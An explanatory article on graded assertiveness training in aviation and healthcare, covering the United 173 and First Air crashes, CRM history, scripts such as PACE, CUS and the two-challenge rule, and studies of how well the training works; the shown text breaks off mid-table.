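# Does graded assertiveness training make junior crew members challenge their superiors?

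## Why crews are trained to challenge their superiors

Graded assertiveness training teaches junior crew members to object to a superior's decision in set steps, each firmer than the last, for as long as the superior ignores them. Airlines were the first to teach assertiveness widely, as part of a teamwork course now called crew resource management (CRM). Hospitals, armed forces and shipping companies later adopted the course.

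The training addresses cases where a junior sees a superior making a mistake but keeps quiet, or drops a hint and hopes the superior will work out the rest. Trainers put much of this down to the authority gradient, the difference in status and power between a superior and a junior in the same crew. Where the gradient is steep, an objection can look like an attack on the superior's authority, and the junior has to go on working with that person afterwards. A challenge here means a junior's explicit objection to something a superior is doing or has decided, such as "We have to land now", rather than a hint such as "How much fuel do we have?"

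### United Airlines Flight 173

On the evening of December 28, 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people aboard was approaching Portland, Oregon. As the landing gear came down, the crew felt a thump and the aircraft swung to the right. A green light showed that the nose wheel was in place, but no light came on for the main wheels. The crew told air traffic control that they had a gear problem and began circling at 5,000 feet.

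The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the next hour in *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). The clock times are easiest to read in *Close-Up*, a reprint of the report by the aviation news site AVweb. The aircraft began circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, which gave it roughly an hour. The crew spent the first half of that hour on the landing gear. They ran through the checks in the manual, looked at the indicators on the wings, which showed the main wheels locked down, and called the company's maintenance staff, who had nothing to add. By then the captain could have landed. Instead, he began preparing the passengers for a rough landing, gave the flight attendants no deadline, and agreed with the company that he would land at about 18:05.

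The other two men in the cockpit kept mentioning fuel. At 17:46 the first officer, who was the second pilot, asked the flight engineer, who managed the aircraft's systems, how much they had. The flight engineer said 5,000 pounds. Two minutes later the first officer asked the captain and got the same answer. At 17:50 the captain asked for a landing weight that assumed another fifteen minutes in the air. "Fifteen minutes?" said the first officer. The flight engineer was more direct, saying it was not enough and that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". Within half a minute, he gave the captain the landing weight he had asked for.

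At 17:56 the first officer asked again how much fuel was left and was told 4,000 pounds. The captain then sent the flight engineer to check on the cabin. At 18:01, with the airport close by, the first officer accepted a turn away from it, and the captain did not object. A minute later the flight engineer, back in his seat, reported "about three on the fuel and that's it". The captain replied with an instruction about the fuel pumps after touchdown.

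At 18:06 the captain announced that they would land. At almost the same moment, the first engine failed. The first officer told him they were losing an engine. The captain asked why, twice, and the first officer answered, "Fuel." Only then, 19 nautical miles from the airport, the captain requested clearance to approach. The aircraft crashed in a wooded suburb at about 18:15, six nautical miles from the airport. The crash killed eight passengers, the flight engineer and a flight attendant.

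The NTSB blamed the captain first, for failing to watch the fuel and failing to respond to what his crew told him about it. It named the other two crew members as contributors. They had mentioned quantities of fuel, but before the first engine failed nobody had said how many minutes were left. At 5,000 pounds, they had less than 23 minutes. The flight engineer's remark about fifteen minutes comes closest to a challenge, and he dropped it as soon as the captain moved on. A graded script is meant to give the junior crew member a second, firmer thing to say at that moment.

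The Board, however, wrote that the two men had failed either to grasp how critical the fuel was or to get their concern across, and it did not choose between the two. It leaned towards the first explanation because it believed that a crew aware of the danger would have talked about time. Later accounts leave out this uncertainty. According to a summary box that AVweb prints in its copy of the report, the first officer knew that fuel was low but failed to say so convincingly. The difference matters to anyone buying the training, because a script can help a junior who has seen the danger and cannot bring himself to spell it out, but it can at most prompt one who has not worked out how long the fuel will last to do so.

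United's operations manual already required the crew to tell the captain at once when they noticed a departure from safe practice.

### How the crash led to CRM

After the crash the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, to urge them to teach "flightdeck resource management". This was to include "participative management for captains", meaning that captains should listen to their crews, and "assertiveness training for other cockpit crewmembers".

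In June 1979, later in the month the Board adopted its report, the US space agency NASA held a workshop for airlines on the subject, where the label "cockpit resource management" took hold. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, by Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, traces the training to this workshop and the NASA research behind it, which attributed most crashes involving human error to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. Flight 173 became the best-known case for the training, but the idea was already circulating. USAir dates its programme to 1979, according to Sellards in *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*, while Helmreich and his co-authors count United's 1981 course as the first comprehensive one in the country.

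United built that course with management consultants, on a model designed for corporate executives. Pilots attended intensive seminars where they diagnosed their own managerial styles. Courses of this generation were meant to correct juniors' unassertiveness and captains' authoritarian habits, and some pilots called the training "charm school". Helmreich and colleagues point out that these courses never clearly defined the right behaviour in a cockpit. Prescribing the exact words to use is one way to address that vagueness.

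Cockpit resource management became crew resource management (CRM) in the mid-1980s, as courses turned from individual style to teamwork. The training later spread to flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) describes training that is now required by law for flight and cabin crew and also covers workload, decision making, fatigue and stress. Because assertiveness is a small part of the training, evidence that a CRM course works is only indirect evidence that its assertiveness lesson works.

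### Counting unchallenged errors

NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) tried to measure how common the problem is. Of 293 accidents to larger US airliners between 1978 and 1990, the Board had given 75 a major investigation, and it had held the flight crew at least partly responsible in 37 of those. (One of the 37 was strictly an incident.) The review identified 302 errors in the records of those 37 flights. Seventy were failures to monitor or challenge, meaning that one crew member made an error and another did not catch it. Such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, or 84 percent.

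Most of the errors that went unchallenged were serious. The Board had already named 53 of the 70 as causes of the accident and another 12 as contributing factors. (The study's executive summary gives slightly lower shares than these counts imply.) First officers accounted for 54 of the 70 failures, flight engineers for six and captains for the other ten, so the total doesn't only count junior crew members who stayed silent.

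Bad tactical decisions, such as continuing an approach that the captain should have abandoned, were also more likely than other errors to go unchallenged. They made up 22 percent of the original errors but 40 percent of the unchallenged ones. In 17 of the accidents, the first officer failed to challenge a decision of this kind by the captain. The NTSB plausibly suggested that a reminder about a forgotten switch is hard to dispute, but that questioning a decision that is the captain's to make may sound like questioning his authority. When the error is a failure to act, there is also no obvious moment to speak, and a first officer can keep waiting in the hope that the captain is about to correct it.

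Flight 173 is among the 37. The Board removed names from its list of errors, but one group of entries clearly matches that flight. There the Board faulted both the first officer and the flight engineer for not voicing concern in time about the minutes of fuel remaining, and for not challenging the decision to keep circling. It did not count any of their remarks about fuel as a challenge.

The figure of 31 in 37 does not show how often junior crew members notice an error and stay silent. The Board could not tell whether a crew member had missed an error or had noticed it and said nothing, and training in speaking up mainly addresses the second. A more serious problem is that the sample contains only accidents. Suppose that captains make a dangerous error on 1,000 flights, that a challenge always prevents a crash, and that one in ten unchallenged errors causes one. If juniors speak up on 900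 of those flights, ten crash. If they speak up on only 500, fifty crash. In both cases, a study of the crashes alone would find that the junior had stayed silent every time.

The real sample is less stark, since crew members did challenge some of the errors, but the records were too incomplete to show how often. The NTSB acknowledged that it could not compare successful crews with unsuccessful ones, or crews with and without CRM classes, the latter because more than 90 percent of its observations on that point were identical. It still recommended compulsory CRM training and simulator practice in challenging errors. That was a reasonable response to the pattern it saw, but the study did not test whether these measures work.

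### How to judge a course

Since the 1979 workshop, people have been asking whether CRM is effective, as Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) remarked. The answer depends on what evaluators measure. They usually sort the measures into four levels, a scheme that goes back to the American management scholar Donald Kirkpatrick.

| Level | What it covers | Example for a course in speaking up |
|---|---|---|
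| Reactions | What trainees think of the course | They rate it as useful |
| Learning | Attitudes and knowledge | They agree that juniors should question captains, and can recite the script |
| Behaviour | What trainees do afterwards | They object when a superior makes a mistake |
| Results | What changes for the organisation | Fewer accidents, or fewer injured patients |

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A first officer can enjoy the course, believe what it teaches and still say nothing to a captain he fears. Who supplies the data also matters. A self-report is what people say about their own attitudes, confidence or behaviour, usually on a questionnaire, whereas observed behaviour is what someone else sees or records them doing. A trainee who ticks "I now speak up more" has given a self-report, even though the statement is about behaviour.

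The best test of the training would be whether it makes flying safer, but Helmreich and colleagues argue that this cannot be measured for airlines. In their view, crashes are so rare, and courses so varied, that accident rates will never support strong conclusions about training over any limited period. Voluntary reports of lesser incidents do not solve the problem, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Helmreich and colleagues therefore rely on attitudes and cockpit behaviour. They prefer to observe crews on ordinary flights, since a crew that works well together under examination may not do so on a normal working day. Pollitt and colleagues cite two large reviews in which trainees liked CRM courses and reported better attitudes and behaviour, but neither review could determine whether organisations became safer.

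Studies at the lower levels usually report an effect size, written d or SMD (standardised mean difference). It is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of scores, which allows comparison between studies that used different scales. Take an invented trial in which 20 trained and 20 untrained juniors each witness ten mistakes by a superior. The trained juniors challenge five on average and the untrained four. In both groups the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is two. Then

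d = (5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained junior does better than about 69 percent of the untrained ones. Even so, the trained juniors still let half the mistakes pass. An effect size measures how far training moved people relative to their differences from one another, not whether they ended up reliable.

With only 40 people, luck could also account for much of the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the training might have no effect or a large one. With 100 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would narrow to roughly 0.2 to 0.8, which excludes zero.

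### The exact question

A fair test of graded assertiveness training compares how often trainees challenge their superiors with how often similar people do after a different kind of training or none. Hints and intentions to speak up don't count as challenges. Comparing a trained group with its own earlier performance is less fair, because the group may improve simply from having seen the exercise before. Results from students in their first month may not apply to first officers with ten years' service. Objecting to an actor one will never meet again is also different from objecting to the captain one flies with tomorrow.

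Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots several years after their first CRM course and found that acceptance of its basic ideas had declined, even among those who had taken refresher training. A test given on the day of the course cannot detect this decline. An organisation that plans to rely on the training needs to know whether, months later, a trained junior is more likely than a comparable untrained one to speak up when a superior with real power over them makes a mistake.

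## The scripts and how to choose between them

A junior who has decided to object needs to know what to say and what to do if it has no effect. Four scripts are in common use: the two-challenge rule, CUS, PACE, and advocacy with inquiry. They differ most in how they end. Some end with the junior's firmest sentence, while others end with the junior taking over or fetching someone who can.

One situation is enough to compare the scripts. A captain is flying an airliner down through cloud towards a runway. The aircraft has sunk below the glide slope, the radio beam that marks the safe path down, and the first officer can see this on the instruments. The safe response is a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Each time the first officer mentions the problem, the captain says "Correcting", but the aircraft keeps sinking.

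### The two-challenge rule

Airlines developed this rule to detect captains who had stopped functioning. A pilot with "subtle incapacitation" looks normal, but his brain does not work properly for some seconds or minutes. According to Flying's *The Human Factor*, research and accidents showed that about a quarter of copilots would let such a captain continue even a wildly unstable approach. *Order in the Cockpit* (Pope, 1988) gives the wording of the "two-communication rule" that United Airlines used and most other crews adopted. Crew members should suspect subtle incapacitation when a colleague "does not respond appropriately to two verbal communications", or does not respond at all to remarks about a significant departure from the standard procedure or flight path.

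That wording covers only what the junior should suspect. Pope reports that most flight managers add a sentence about what to do: if safety is about to suffer, "the pilot not flying will assume command and control of the aircraft". A pilot writing in the U.S. Army's *Crew Coordination Saved the Day* advises asking twice and taking the controls if there is no response. The pilot had twice asked the other crew member whether he saw a nearby helicopter, got no answer, and took over. African Pilot (2025) reports that new guidelines from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, still treat a failure to answer two verbal prompts at a critical moment as a warning sign.

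Hospitals borrowed the rule but changed its purpose and its final step. AHRQ's *Tool*, a teaching page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which runs the hospital teamwork course TeamSTEPPS, presents it as a way to handle disagreements about a patient's care. If a team member's first objection has no effect, they must voice the concern "at least two times". If the outcome is still unacceptable, they must go to a supervisor and, if necessary, further up the chain of command. The colleague being challenged must acknowledge the concern. AHRQ would reserve the rule for cases where someone may be seriously harmed. It adds that anyone who discovers an essential safety breach should be able to "stop the line", which halts the work until the team has dealt with the problem.

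AHRQ's own example is mild. A woman who has had a tooth out needs soft food, and her aide tells a dietary aide that he has brought the wrong meal. He disagrees, her aide explains, and he takes the tray back to talk to his supervisor. Neither aide clearly outranks the other, and the one who goes to the supervisor is the one who was challenged, so a junior doctor who has to contradict a consultant won't learn much from the example.

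The hospital rule has a broader trigger than the cockpit rule, because a polite refusal can set it off as easily as silence, but it usually ends less drastically, with a call for help.

### CUS, PACE, and advocacy with inquiry

CUS consists of three sentences: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable", and "this is a safety issue". The Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) describes them as an escalating sequence, which staff continue "until the concern is addressed". According to MedPro Group, which insures healthcare providers, AHRQ considers CUS helpful when nobody seems to be paying attention, and staff should save it for urgent situations. The sentences are easy to remember, and colleagues who have taken the same course should recognise them. But CUS includes no proposal for what the superior should do and no fourth step if the superior disagrees.

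The researcher Robert Besco developed PACE, and the blog post AkitaOnRails' *[Off-Topic] Intervene or Not?* (2009) reproduces his phrases. The copilot first probes ("Captain, I need to understand why we are flying like this") and then alerts the captain that the current course is "drastically reducing our safety margins". The copilot next challenges the captain, telling him that he is putting the aircraft in "irreversible and immediate danger" and must choose a safer course. The fourth step is an emergency warning that the copilot will take control unless the captain acts at once. The copilot takes over only after that warning. If the captain holds on to the controls, the copilot calls him by his first name and loudly tells him to take his hands off them.

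In Besco's version, all four letters stand for things to say, and taking control is a fifth step. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11H0002* makes taking control the fourth step. In its example of an approach that has gone too low, the "E" is "Captain, I have control. Go around, max power, flaps 10." An organisation can therefore buy a PACE course without knowing whether its juniors will learn to take control or only to threaten to. The Board's third step is also more practical. It gives the captain the remedy, "We have to go around," whereas Besco's 29-word challenge leaves the captain to work it out.

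A speaker can skip steps in either version. The Canadian Board writes that a pilot may go straight from a probe to the emergency step, or begin with the emergency step if the danger is extreme. The Nautical Institute's *The PACE model and assertiveness*, which adapts the script for ships, says that not every step may be necessary. In its example, a chief officer orders a sailor into a freshwater tank, and the third officer asks the chief why he is sending the sailor in before anyone has tested the air. The Institute argues that grading lowers the risk of a confrontation. A question gives the superior a chance to explain the order, or to change it without admitting a mistake.

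Advocacy with inquiry gives the superior the same chance in a single step. The junior says what he sees and what he thinks about it, then asks for the superior's reasoning. A first officer might say, "I see us a dot low and still sinking, and I think we should go around. How do you see it?" The question matters because the junior may be wrong. The captain could have spotted a faulty instrument, or a surgeon may know something about the patient that the nurse does not. MedPro Group describes a similar but longer technique: open the discussion, state the concern, state the problem, offer a solution and obtain agreement. It has no step for a superior who doesn't agree. The American Hospital Association's *TeamSTEPPS Pocket Guide* (2024) lists "Advocacy and Assertion", the two-challenge rule and CUS one after another. This order makes sense because a junior can use the first to phrase an objection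 and the second to decide when to stop talking.

Under the approach described above, the scripts would run roughly as follows. The PACE row uses the Canadian Board's example with the third step shortened, and the other wordings are illustrations.

| Script | What the first officer says | What happens after another "Correcting" |
|---|---|---|
| Two-challenge rule, cockpit form | "We're a dot low." Then: "Captain, we're still low. Go around." | If only silence counts as being ignored, nothing. If an inadequate response counts, the first officer takes control. |
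| Two-challenge rule, hospital form | The same two sentences | The first officer should call a supervisor, but there is none in the cockpit. |
| CUS | "I'm concerned that we're low." "I'm uncomfortable continuing." "This is a safety issue." | The script is over. |
| PACE | "Captain, are you showing us below the glideslope?" "Captain, I show us 1 dot below the glideslope." "We are at risk of crashing. We have to go around." | "Captain, I have control." The first officer flies the go-around. |
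| Advocacy with inquiry | "I see us a dot low and still sinking, and I think we should go around. How do you see it?" | The first officer has to judge whether "Correcting" is a good enough answer. |

### How pilots word a correction

The scripts rest on an assumption that juniors, left to themselves, are too indirect. Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Judith Orasanu of NASA tested this in the 1990s. In the first of four studies, which Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, summarise, 69 captains and 88 first officers from three US airlines read eight short descriptions of incidents. In each one the other pilot was flying and had made an error, and the participant wrote down exactly what he would say. One incident had the aircraft heading for a storm 25 miles ahead. The researchers sorted requests into six classes, with these examples:

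| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* reports that captains mostly gave commands and first officers mostly hinted, with each group using its preferred form about three times as often as the other group did. In riskier incidents, the share of first officers' requests that were commands, obligation statements or suggestions rose from 24 to 47 percent, with obligation statements alone rising from 4 to 16 percent. Hints were still their most common choice, and they hinted more when the risk was high and the captain's error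 was also embarrassing. This is a problem because a plain objection is most needed when a captain makes a big mistake in a dangerous situation.

When 376 pilots from three European countries did the same exercise, first officers again favoured hints overall. The gap between the ranks was smaller than among the Americans, and in one group the first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high. In earlier attitude surveys, by contrast, American crews had seemed less hierarchical than European ones. A small study of female US pilots found that their directness depended on rank rather than gender, although the women gave reasons for their requests more often than men did.

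For the last study, 31 captains and 32 first officers imagined that they had just made each error themselves and rated how well various corrections would work on them. Both ranks rated commands poorly. Captains rated first officers' obligation statements, preferences and hints significantly higher than commands, and first officers also preferred obligation statements from captains. Obligation statements were rated above commands even in high-risk incidents. Adding a reason raised the ratings further without making a request seem less direct.

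This is decent evidence for wording that gives a reason, followed by "we need to" and an action. PACE's third step has that form in the Canadian wording, as does well-made advocacy, but the first two PACE steps do not. Fischer and Orasanu count "I show you 15 kts slow" as a hint, so they would presumably count "I show us 1 dot below the glideslope" as one too. A first officer who stops halfway through PACE has done little more than untrained first officers already do. CUS has a similar weakness because "I am uncomfortable" does not specify an action, although "this is a safety issue" is at least an open objection. Juniors can fix this by adding a request to each sentence.

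The high ratings for hints deserve less trust. The captains had just read a description of their own mistake, so they knew what every hint referred to. A captain who has not noticed the problem lacks that help. Fischer cites the linguist Charlotte Linde, whose analysis of real crew conversation found that captains were less likely to act on first officers' suggestions when these were indirect. The definition of effectiveness also biased the ratings toward hints. The top mark went to words that suited the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate", so a rude command would have scored badly even if it saved the aircraft.

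These were also written answers, given in safety, and they covered only the first attempt to correct an error. Fischer writes that the researchers do not know what a first officer would do after that attempt failed. She advises that training identify follow-up strategies for when a captain doesn't respond adequately. Graded assertiveness is a set of such strategies. The experiments support its diagnosis of the problem and some of its wording, but they did not test the escalation.

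### How the scripts fail

A junior crew member can start well and then give up. On January 13, 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 with ice on its wings was accelerating for take-off in Washington, and a frozen sensor was making the engines appear more powerful than they were. In the transcript that Fischer reproduces, the first officer said, "That don't seem right, does it?" and a few seconds later, "Ah, that's not right." The captain said that it was. "Naw, I don't think that's right," said the first officer, and then, after seven seconds, "Ah, maybe it is." The aircraft crashed into the Potomac River. His second and third remarks were explicit enough to count as challenges, but he had no next step that did not depend on persuading the captain. A rule that applies only when the captain stays silent would not have given him one, because the captain had answered him.

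Pope described this loophole in 1988. In his hypothetical example, a captain strays from his course and assigned altitude without explanation. The junior pilot asks, "Are you all right, sir?" and the captain sneers, "Of course!" The junior pilot concludes that the captain is fit, and the aircraft banks again. A courteous captain would create the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because "Thanks, I've got it" sounds like proof that the system is working.

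Something close to this happened in August 2011, when a First Air Boeing 737 crashed while approaching Resolute Bay in northern Canada, killing 12 of the 15 people aboard. A compass error had led the captain to believe he was turning back towards the runway's centreline when the aircraft was drifting further from it. The first officer knew something was wrong and tried many times to say so. Company procedures required a go-around at two points, and the Canadian Board found that he tried to communicate this both times, but not as clearly as he could have. Near the end he called the captain by his first name. About two seconds later an automatic warning sounded, and the first officer told the captain to go around. The captain began to do so, but it was too late to avoid hitting the ground.

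First Air had a two-communication rule, but it authorised a takeover only if the pilot flying was obviously or subtly incapacitated. This captain was answering questions and moving the controls. The Board decided in hindsight that his persistence was a sign of subtle incapacitation, probably caused by stress and workload. The first officer, who was new to the 737, would have had to recognise this during a rushed approach. The company had no other policy on how to deal with a captain who was responsive but wrong, and none that gave a first officer the authority to do so. The Board concluded that the first officer "was limited to an advisory role".

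The Board's remedy is a policy that clearly lets a first officer escalate as far as taking control, backed by practice in realistic scenarios. The policy is necessary, but the Board's other cases suggest that it is not enough. At Yogyakarta, Indonesia, in 2007, a captain repeatedly ignored warnings to go around and ran off the end of the runway, killing 21 people. Under company instructions the first officer should have taken control, but he did not. In July 2011 the first officer of a Sikorsky helicopter did not intervene during an accidental descent that ended 38 feet above the sea, although the operator's two-challenge rule required him to. At Mangalore, India, in 2010, a first officer advised the captain three times to go around before a crash that killed 158 people, though in that case investigators found the instructions ambiguous. The Board picked these cases because nobody took over,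 so they cannot show how often first officers do, only that a junior can have formal authority to take control and still not use it.

### Choosing the last step

Companies also have reasons to hesitate before authorising a takeover. Pope warns that if the captain is healthy and stubborn, two pilots may end up fighting over the controls. He reports that some managers therefore softened their extra sentence to say that the junior pilot "shall be prepared to assume command of the flight". That wording avoids the fight by leaving the decision to the junior pilot's nerve, which the rule was supposed to replace. Pope thought that the rule's real use was to restart conversation, and that a well-trained crew should never need the second communication. He is probably right about ordinary lapses, but restarting conversation does not help when a captain replies and carries on anyway.

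A better trigger would be the state of the aircraft. On the First Air approach, a rule could have required the first officer to fly a go-around if the approach was outside limits and the captain had not started one after the second call. The first officer would not have needed to judge the captain's mind, and a reply of "Correcting" would not have given the captain more time. AHRQ's hospital rule already works somewhat like this, since the junior staff member checks whether the outcome is acceptable rather than whether anyone replied.

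The right ending also depends on whether the junior can do the superior's job. A first officer is a qualified pilot, and crews practise go-arounds, which usually take only extra fuel and a few minutes. By contrast, a nurse who watches an anaesthetist repeatedly fail to get a breathing tube into a patient can't take over, and just making him stop would leave the patient without oxygen. Her script should end with a call for a second anaesthetist, and the hospital should tell her in advance whom to call and that she needs nobody's permission. Where stopping is safe, as with an operation that has not begun, "stop the line" is enough. A junior whose consent the superior needs could withhold it. CUS or advocacy with inquiry can supply the words in any of these settings, but an organisation that teaches either one alone still has to decide what happens when the superior says no.

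## How the scripts are taught, and which methods change what people do

A junior can memorise any of these scripts in a few minutes, but using one on a superior is harder. Courses mostly teach this through behaviour modelling, a method that spread among employers from 1974. Training & Development's *The new look of behavior modeling* (1996) lists its five parts: an overview of the skill, a video of someone doing it well, practice, feedback, and a discussion of how to use the skill at work. Courses in speaking up follow much the same order. An actor or instructor usually plays the superior, and the feedback is a longer discussion called a debriefing.

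### The parts of a course

Trainers use lectures to change knowledge and attitudes. They explain the authority gradient, go through an accident and set out the script. An introductory CRM course typically takes two or three days in a classroom, according to *Flightcrew CRM Training Evaluation and Effectiveness*, a student thesis from Leiden University. A pilot can finish the course without ever saying the script aloud. The NTSB found that the CRM training of a first officer involved in a 2009 accident had included no role-play. The Board called role-play "essential for effective assertiveness training" and asked the FAA to require more of it, Flight Safety Foundation reports.

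The demonstration shows trainees what a challenge sounds like, ideally next to a failed one, so they can tell an objection from a hint. Some hospitals also use videos of senior staff to persuade juniors that objections are welcome, but persuasion may not be enough. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, which covers 14 healthcare studies published between 1999 and 2018, describes a study by O'Connor and colleagues, who showed interns videos of senior physicians recalling times when their own assertiveness had been tested. The interns did not get significantly better at speaking up in exercises with actors playing patients.

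Rehearsal gives trainees experience of objecting to someone face to face. In *Speaking Up Against Hierarchy*, 83 nursing students each had to give an injection while a senior nurse told them the wrong way to find the injection site. The students waited in a private room beforehand so that nobody could warn them. They had to question the instruction and then voice their concern a second time before the senior nurse corrected it. This is a good first exercise, but because the superior always gives way at the second attempt, it doesn't prepare juniors for a superior who keeps resisting, which is when they most need a script.

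People find it hard to challenge a colleague even when that colleague is not their superior. *Twelve Tips for running in-situ simulation during a Coronavirus pandemic* describes an exercise in which newly qualified doctors had just worked out that their patient probably had COVID-19 when an auxiliary nurse came in with a tea trolley and no protective equipment. Many of the doctors struggled to challenge the nurse, who did not outrank them. Some of the difficulty of challenging a superior must therefore be the ordinary awkwardness of correcting a colleague, and the authority gradient adds to it.

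The trainers in that exercise introduced PACE and a version of CUS during the debriefing, when the doctors had just discovered why they might need them. A debriefing lets trainees review what they said, work out why they held back and find better words. Dufresne, whose study of anaesthesia teams appears in the same systematic review, found that teams felt less safe to speak when the person leading the debriefing made negative judgements, or mixed opinions with questions in the first ten minutes. That mixture is advocacy with inquiry, so a technique that suits a junior addressing a superior may be a poor way for an instructor to open a discussion. Instructors still need something more specific to say than "be more assertive", and the Center for Medical Simulation's *Introducing the Advocacy-Inquiry Rubric (AIR)!* offers a seven-point scale for rating how well someone uses the technique.

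The last part of the course is the return to work, with refreshers to stop the skill from fading. In Bihar, India, mentors trained nurses in simulated emergencies and then worked beside them on real cases of dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. One mentor quoted in *Simulation-enhanced nurse mentoring to improve preeclampsia and eclampsia care* said that some nurses were using the two-challenge rule with doctors, for example by telling them that a diuretic alone would not prevent convulsions. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from one mentor's account how often it happened.

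Nobody has established how often training should be refreshed. In the systematic review, some researchers thought a longer programme would have worked better. In one study, staff who attended more sessions about reporting medical errors changed their attitudes more, but keen staff may have attended more often. Even so, single sessions are common. Aunger, Ungureanu and colleagues (2025), in *Systematically analyzing behavior change techniques used in 44 interventions*, looked at programmes against rudeness and bullying among healthcare staff, some of which use role-play to teach people to speak up. Fifteen of the 44 programmes were one-off sessions. The evaluations were too poor to show which techniques worked.

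### Can an employer leave out the practice?

Lectures are easier to provide than role-play, which takes time for each trainee and needs an instructor who is comfortable running it and giving feedback. *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness* (Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker, 1996) tested whether role-play is necessary.

One training study gave 60 college students training that either focused on attitudes or taught assertiveness as a skill. Both kinds improved attitudes towards speaking up in a team, but behaviour changed only when students had practised and received feedback. Questionnaires alone would have shown improvement from both kinds, so an evaluator relying on them might have chosen whichever was cheaper.

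This result is the best reason to insist on rehearsal, but the study divided only 60 people between at least two kinds of training, so it could easily have missed a small effect of the attitude training on behaviour. The participants were also students, not aircrew, so no one was risking a career by objecting. Smith-Jentsch and colleagues counted a wide range of behaviour as assertive, including offering help, suggesting solutions and giving a teammate feedback, and only some of this would qualify as a challenge. The finding therefore supports practice as a way to get people to speak in a team, but it doesn't show how much practice they need before they will contradict a captain.

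Two further studies in the same paper show why a general assertiveness questionnaire is a poor way to choose crew members or to check whether a course has worked. The first, with 149 students, found that assertiveness has several distinct components. Assertive behaviour in a team was associated with a tendency to direct others and to think independently, but had little to do with defending one's own interests or being socially confident, so someone who readily sends back a cold meal may still say nothing in a cockpit. The second, with 225 business students, found that how well people's own answers matched their teammates' ratings depended on whether the questions concerned friends, strangers or work.

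### The two-challenge rule in a staged operation

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught anaesthesia trainees the two-challenge rule in a debriefing and compared how they spoke up in simulated operations before and after it. The simulations gave trainees openings to challenge a surgeon, a senior anaesthetist and a circulating nurse, who fetches supplies and supports the team.

The trainees' challenges improved, but the systematic review classes the results as mixed. Pian-Smith and colleagues had expected much higher scores, because they had told the trainees there would be opportunities to speak up. Trainees who are told to look for something to object to have a large advantage over trainees doing ordinary work.

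The trainees were also less likely to challenge the nurse than the doctors. If fear of superiors alone explained silence, the nurse should have been the easiest to challenge. The review suggests the trainees did not appreciate the nurse's role. They may also have thought the nurse's mistake mattered less.

There was no control group, so repeating the exercise may explain some of the improvement. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) compared two groups of anaesthesia trainees. Those taught to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those given general teamwork training.

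### Virtual reality in South Korea

Virtual reality (VR) lets trainees rehearse without hired actors. They wear a headset, move around a simulated ward and have to speak up when something goes wrong. Two South Korean studies from 2025 compared VR with cheaper teaching methods.

Hur, Choi and Jung (2025), in *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program*, taught the two-challenge rule and CUS to 36 nurses in their first months of work. The first 18 to join had 110 minutes of lecture, video and discussion, and the next 18 had 200 minutes of training built around VR. On a five-point questionnaire about how clearly they communicated, the VR group rose from 4.21 to 4.64, then slipped to 4.42 after six weeks. The lecture group rose from 4.13 to 4.46 and stayed there. The groups' scores did not differ significantly at any point. The VR group's attitudes to working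 with doctors improved more, and it largely kept that gain, but it had almost twice as much training. After six weeks, the two groups reported similar numbers of errors and near misses.

Hur and colleagues conclude that the programme improved assertive communication, but they never observed how the nurses communicated. The clarity questionnaire began as a form for observers, and the Korean version asks nurses to rate themselves. Hur and colleagues suggest that the VR nurses' scores later dipped because the nurses might have become stricter judges of their own performance. That is possible, which is a good reason not to rely on self-ratings.

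Jeong and Kim (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety*, recorded what trainees said. They drew lots to assign one university to VR training and another to group discussion. Twenty-eight final-year nursing students at the first played ten VR scenarios, while 28 at the second discussed three of the same scenarios in groups of four. Both sessions took 150 minutes. Self-reported speaking up, measured on a five-question scale scored out of 25, rose from 16.4 to 19.5 in the VR group and from 16.8 to 18.3 in the discussion group.

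The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.108), but the study was too small to show that the methods are equally good. The final scores give an effect size of about 0.5 in favour of VR, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 1.0. The discussion group gained more on three other questionnaires, about control over safety, confidence in clinical decisions and safety practices. Since each method was used at only one university, any of these differences could be due to differences between the universities. The study also had no untrained group, so it can't show how much of the rise was due to training.

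During the VR session, a researcher listened to each student and marked each response as adequate, inadequate (unclear or wrong for the situation) or absent. The students began with the scenarios classed as easy and worked up to the difficult ones.

| No. | Level | Situation | Adequate | Inadequate | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | A nurse mishears an instruction and prepares bladder-rinsing fluid for a vein | 3 | 2 | 23 |
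| 9 | Low | The surgical paperwork says left eye, an earlier record says right | 13 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 | Low | A patient with a pacemaker goes for an MRI scan | 4 | 3 | 21 |
| 2 | Medium | A doctor orders a whole 150 mg ampoule of an antibiotic for a 4.4 kg baby | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| 3 | Medium | A busy nurse asks a colleague to give a wrongly mixed potassium drip | 16 | 5 | 7 |
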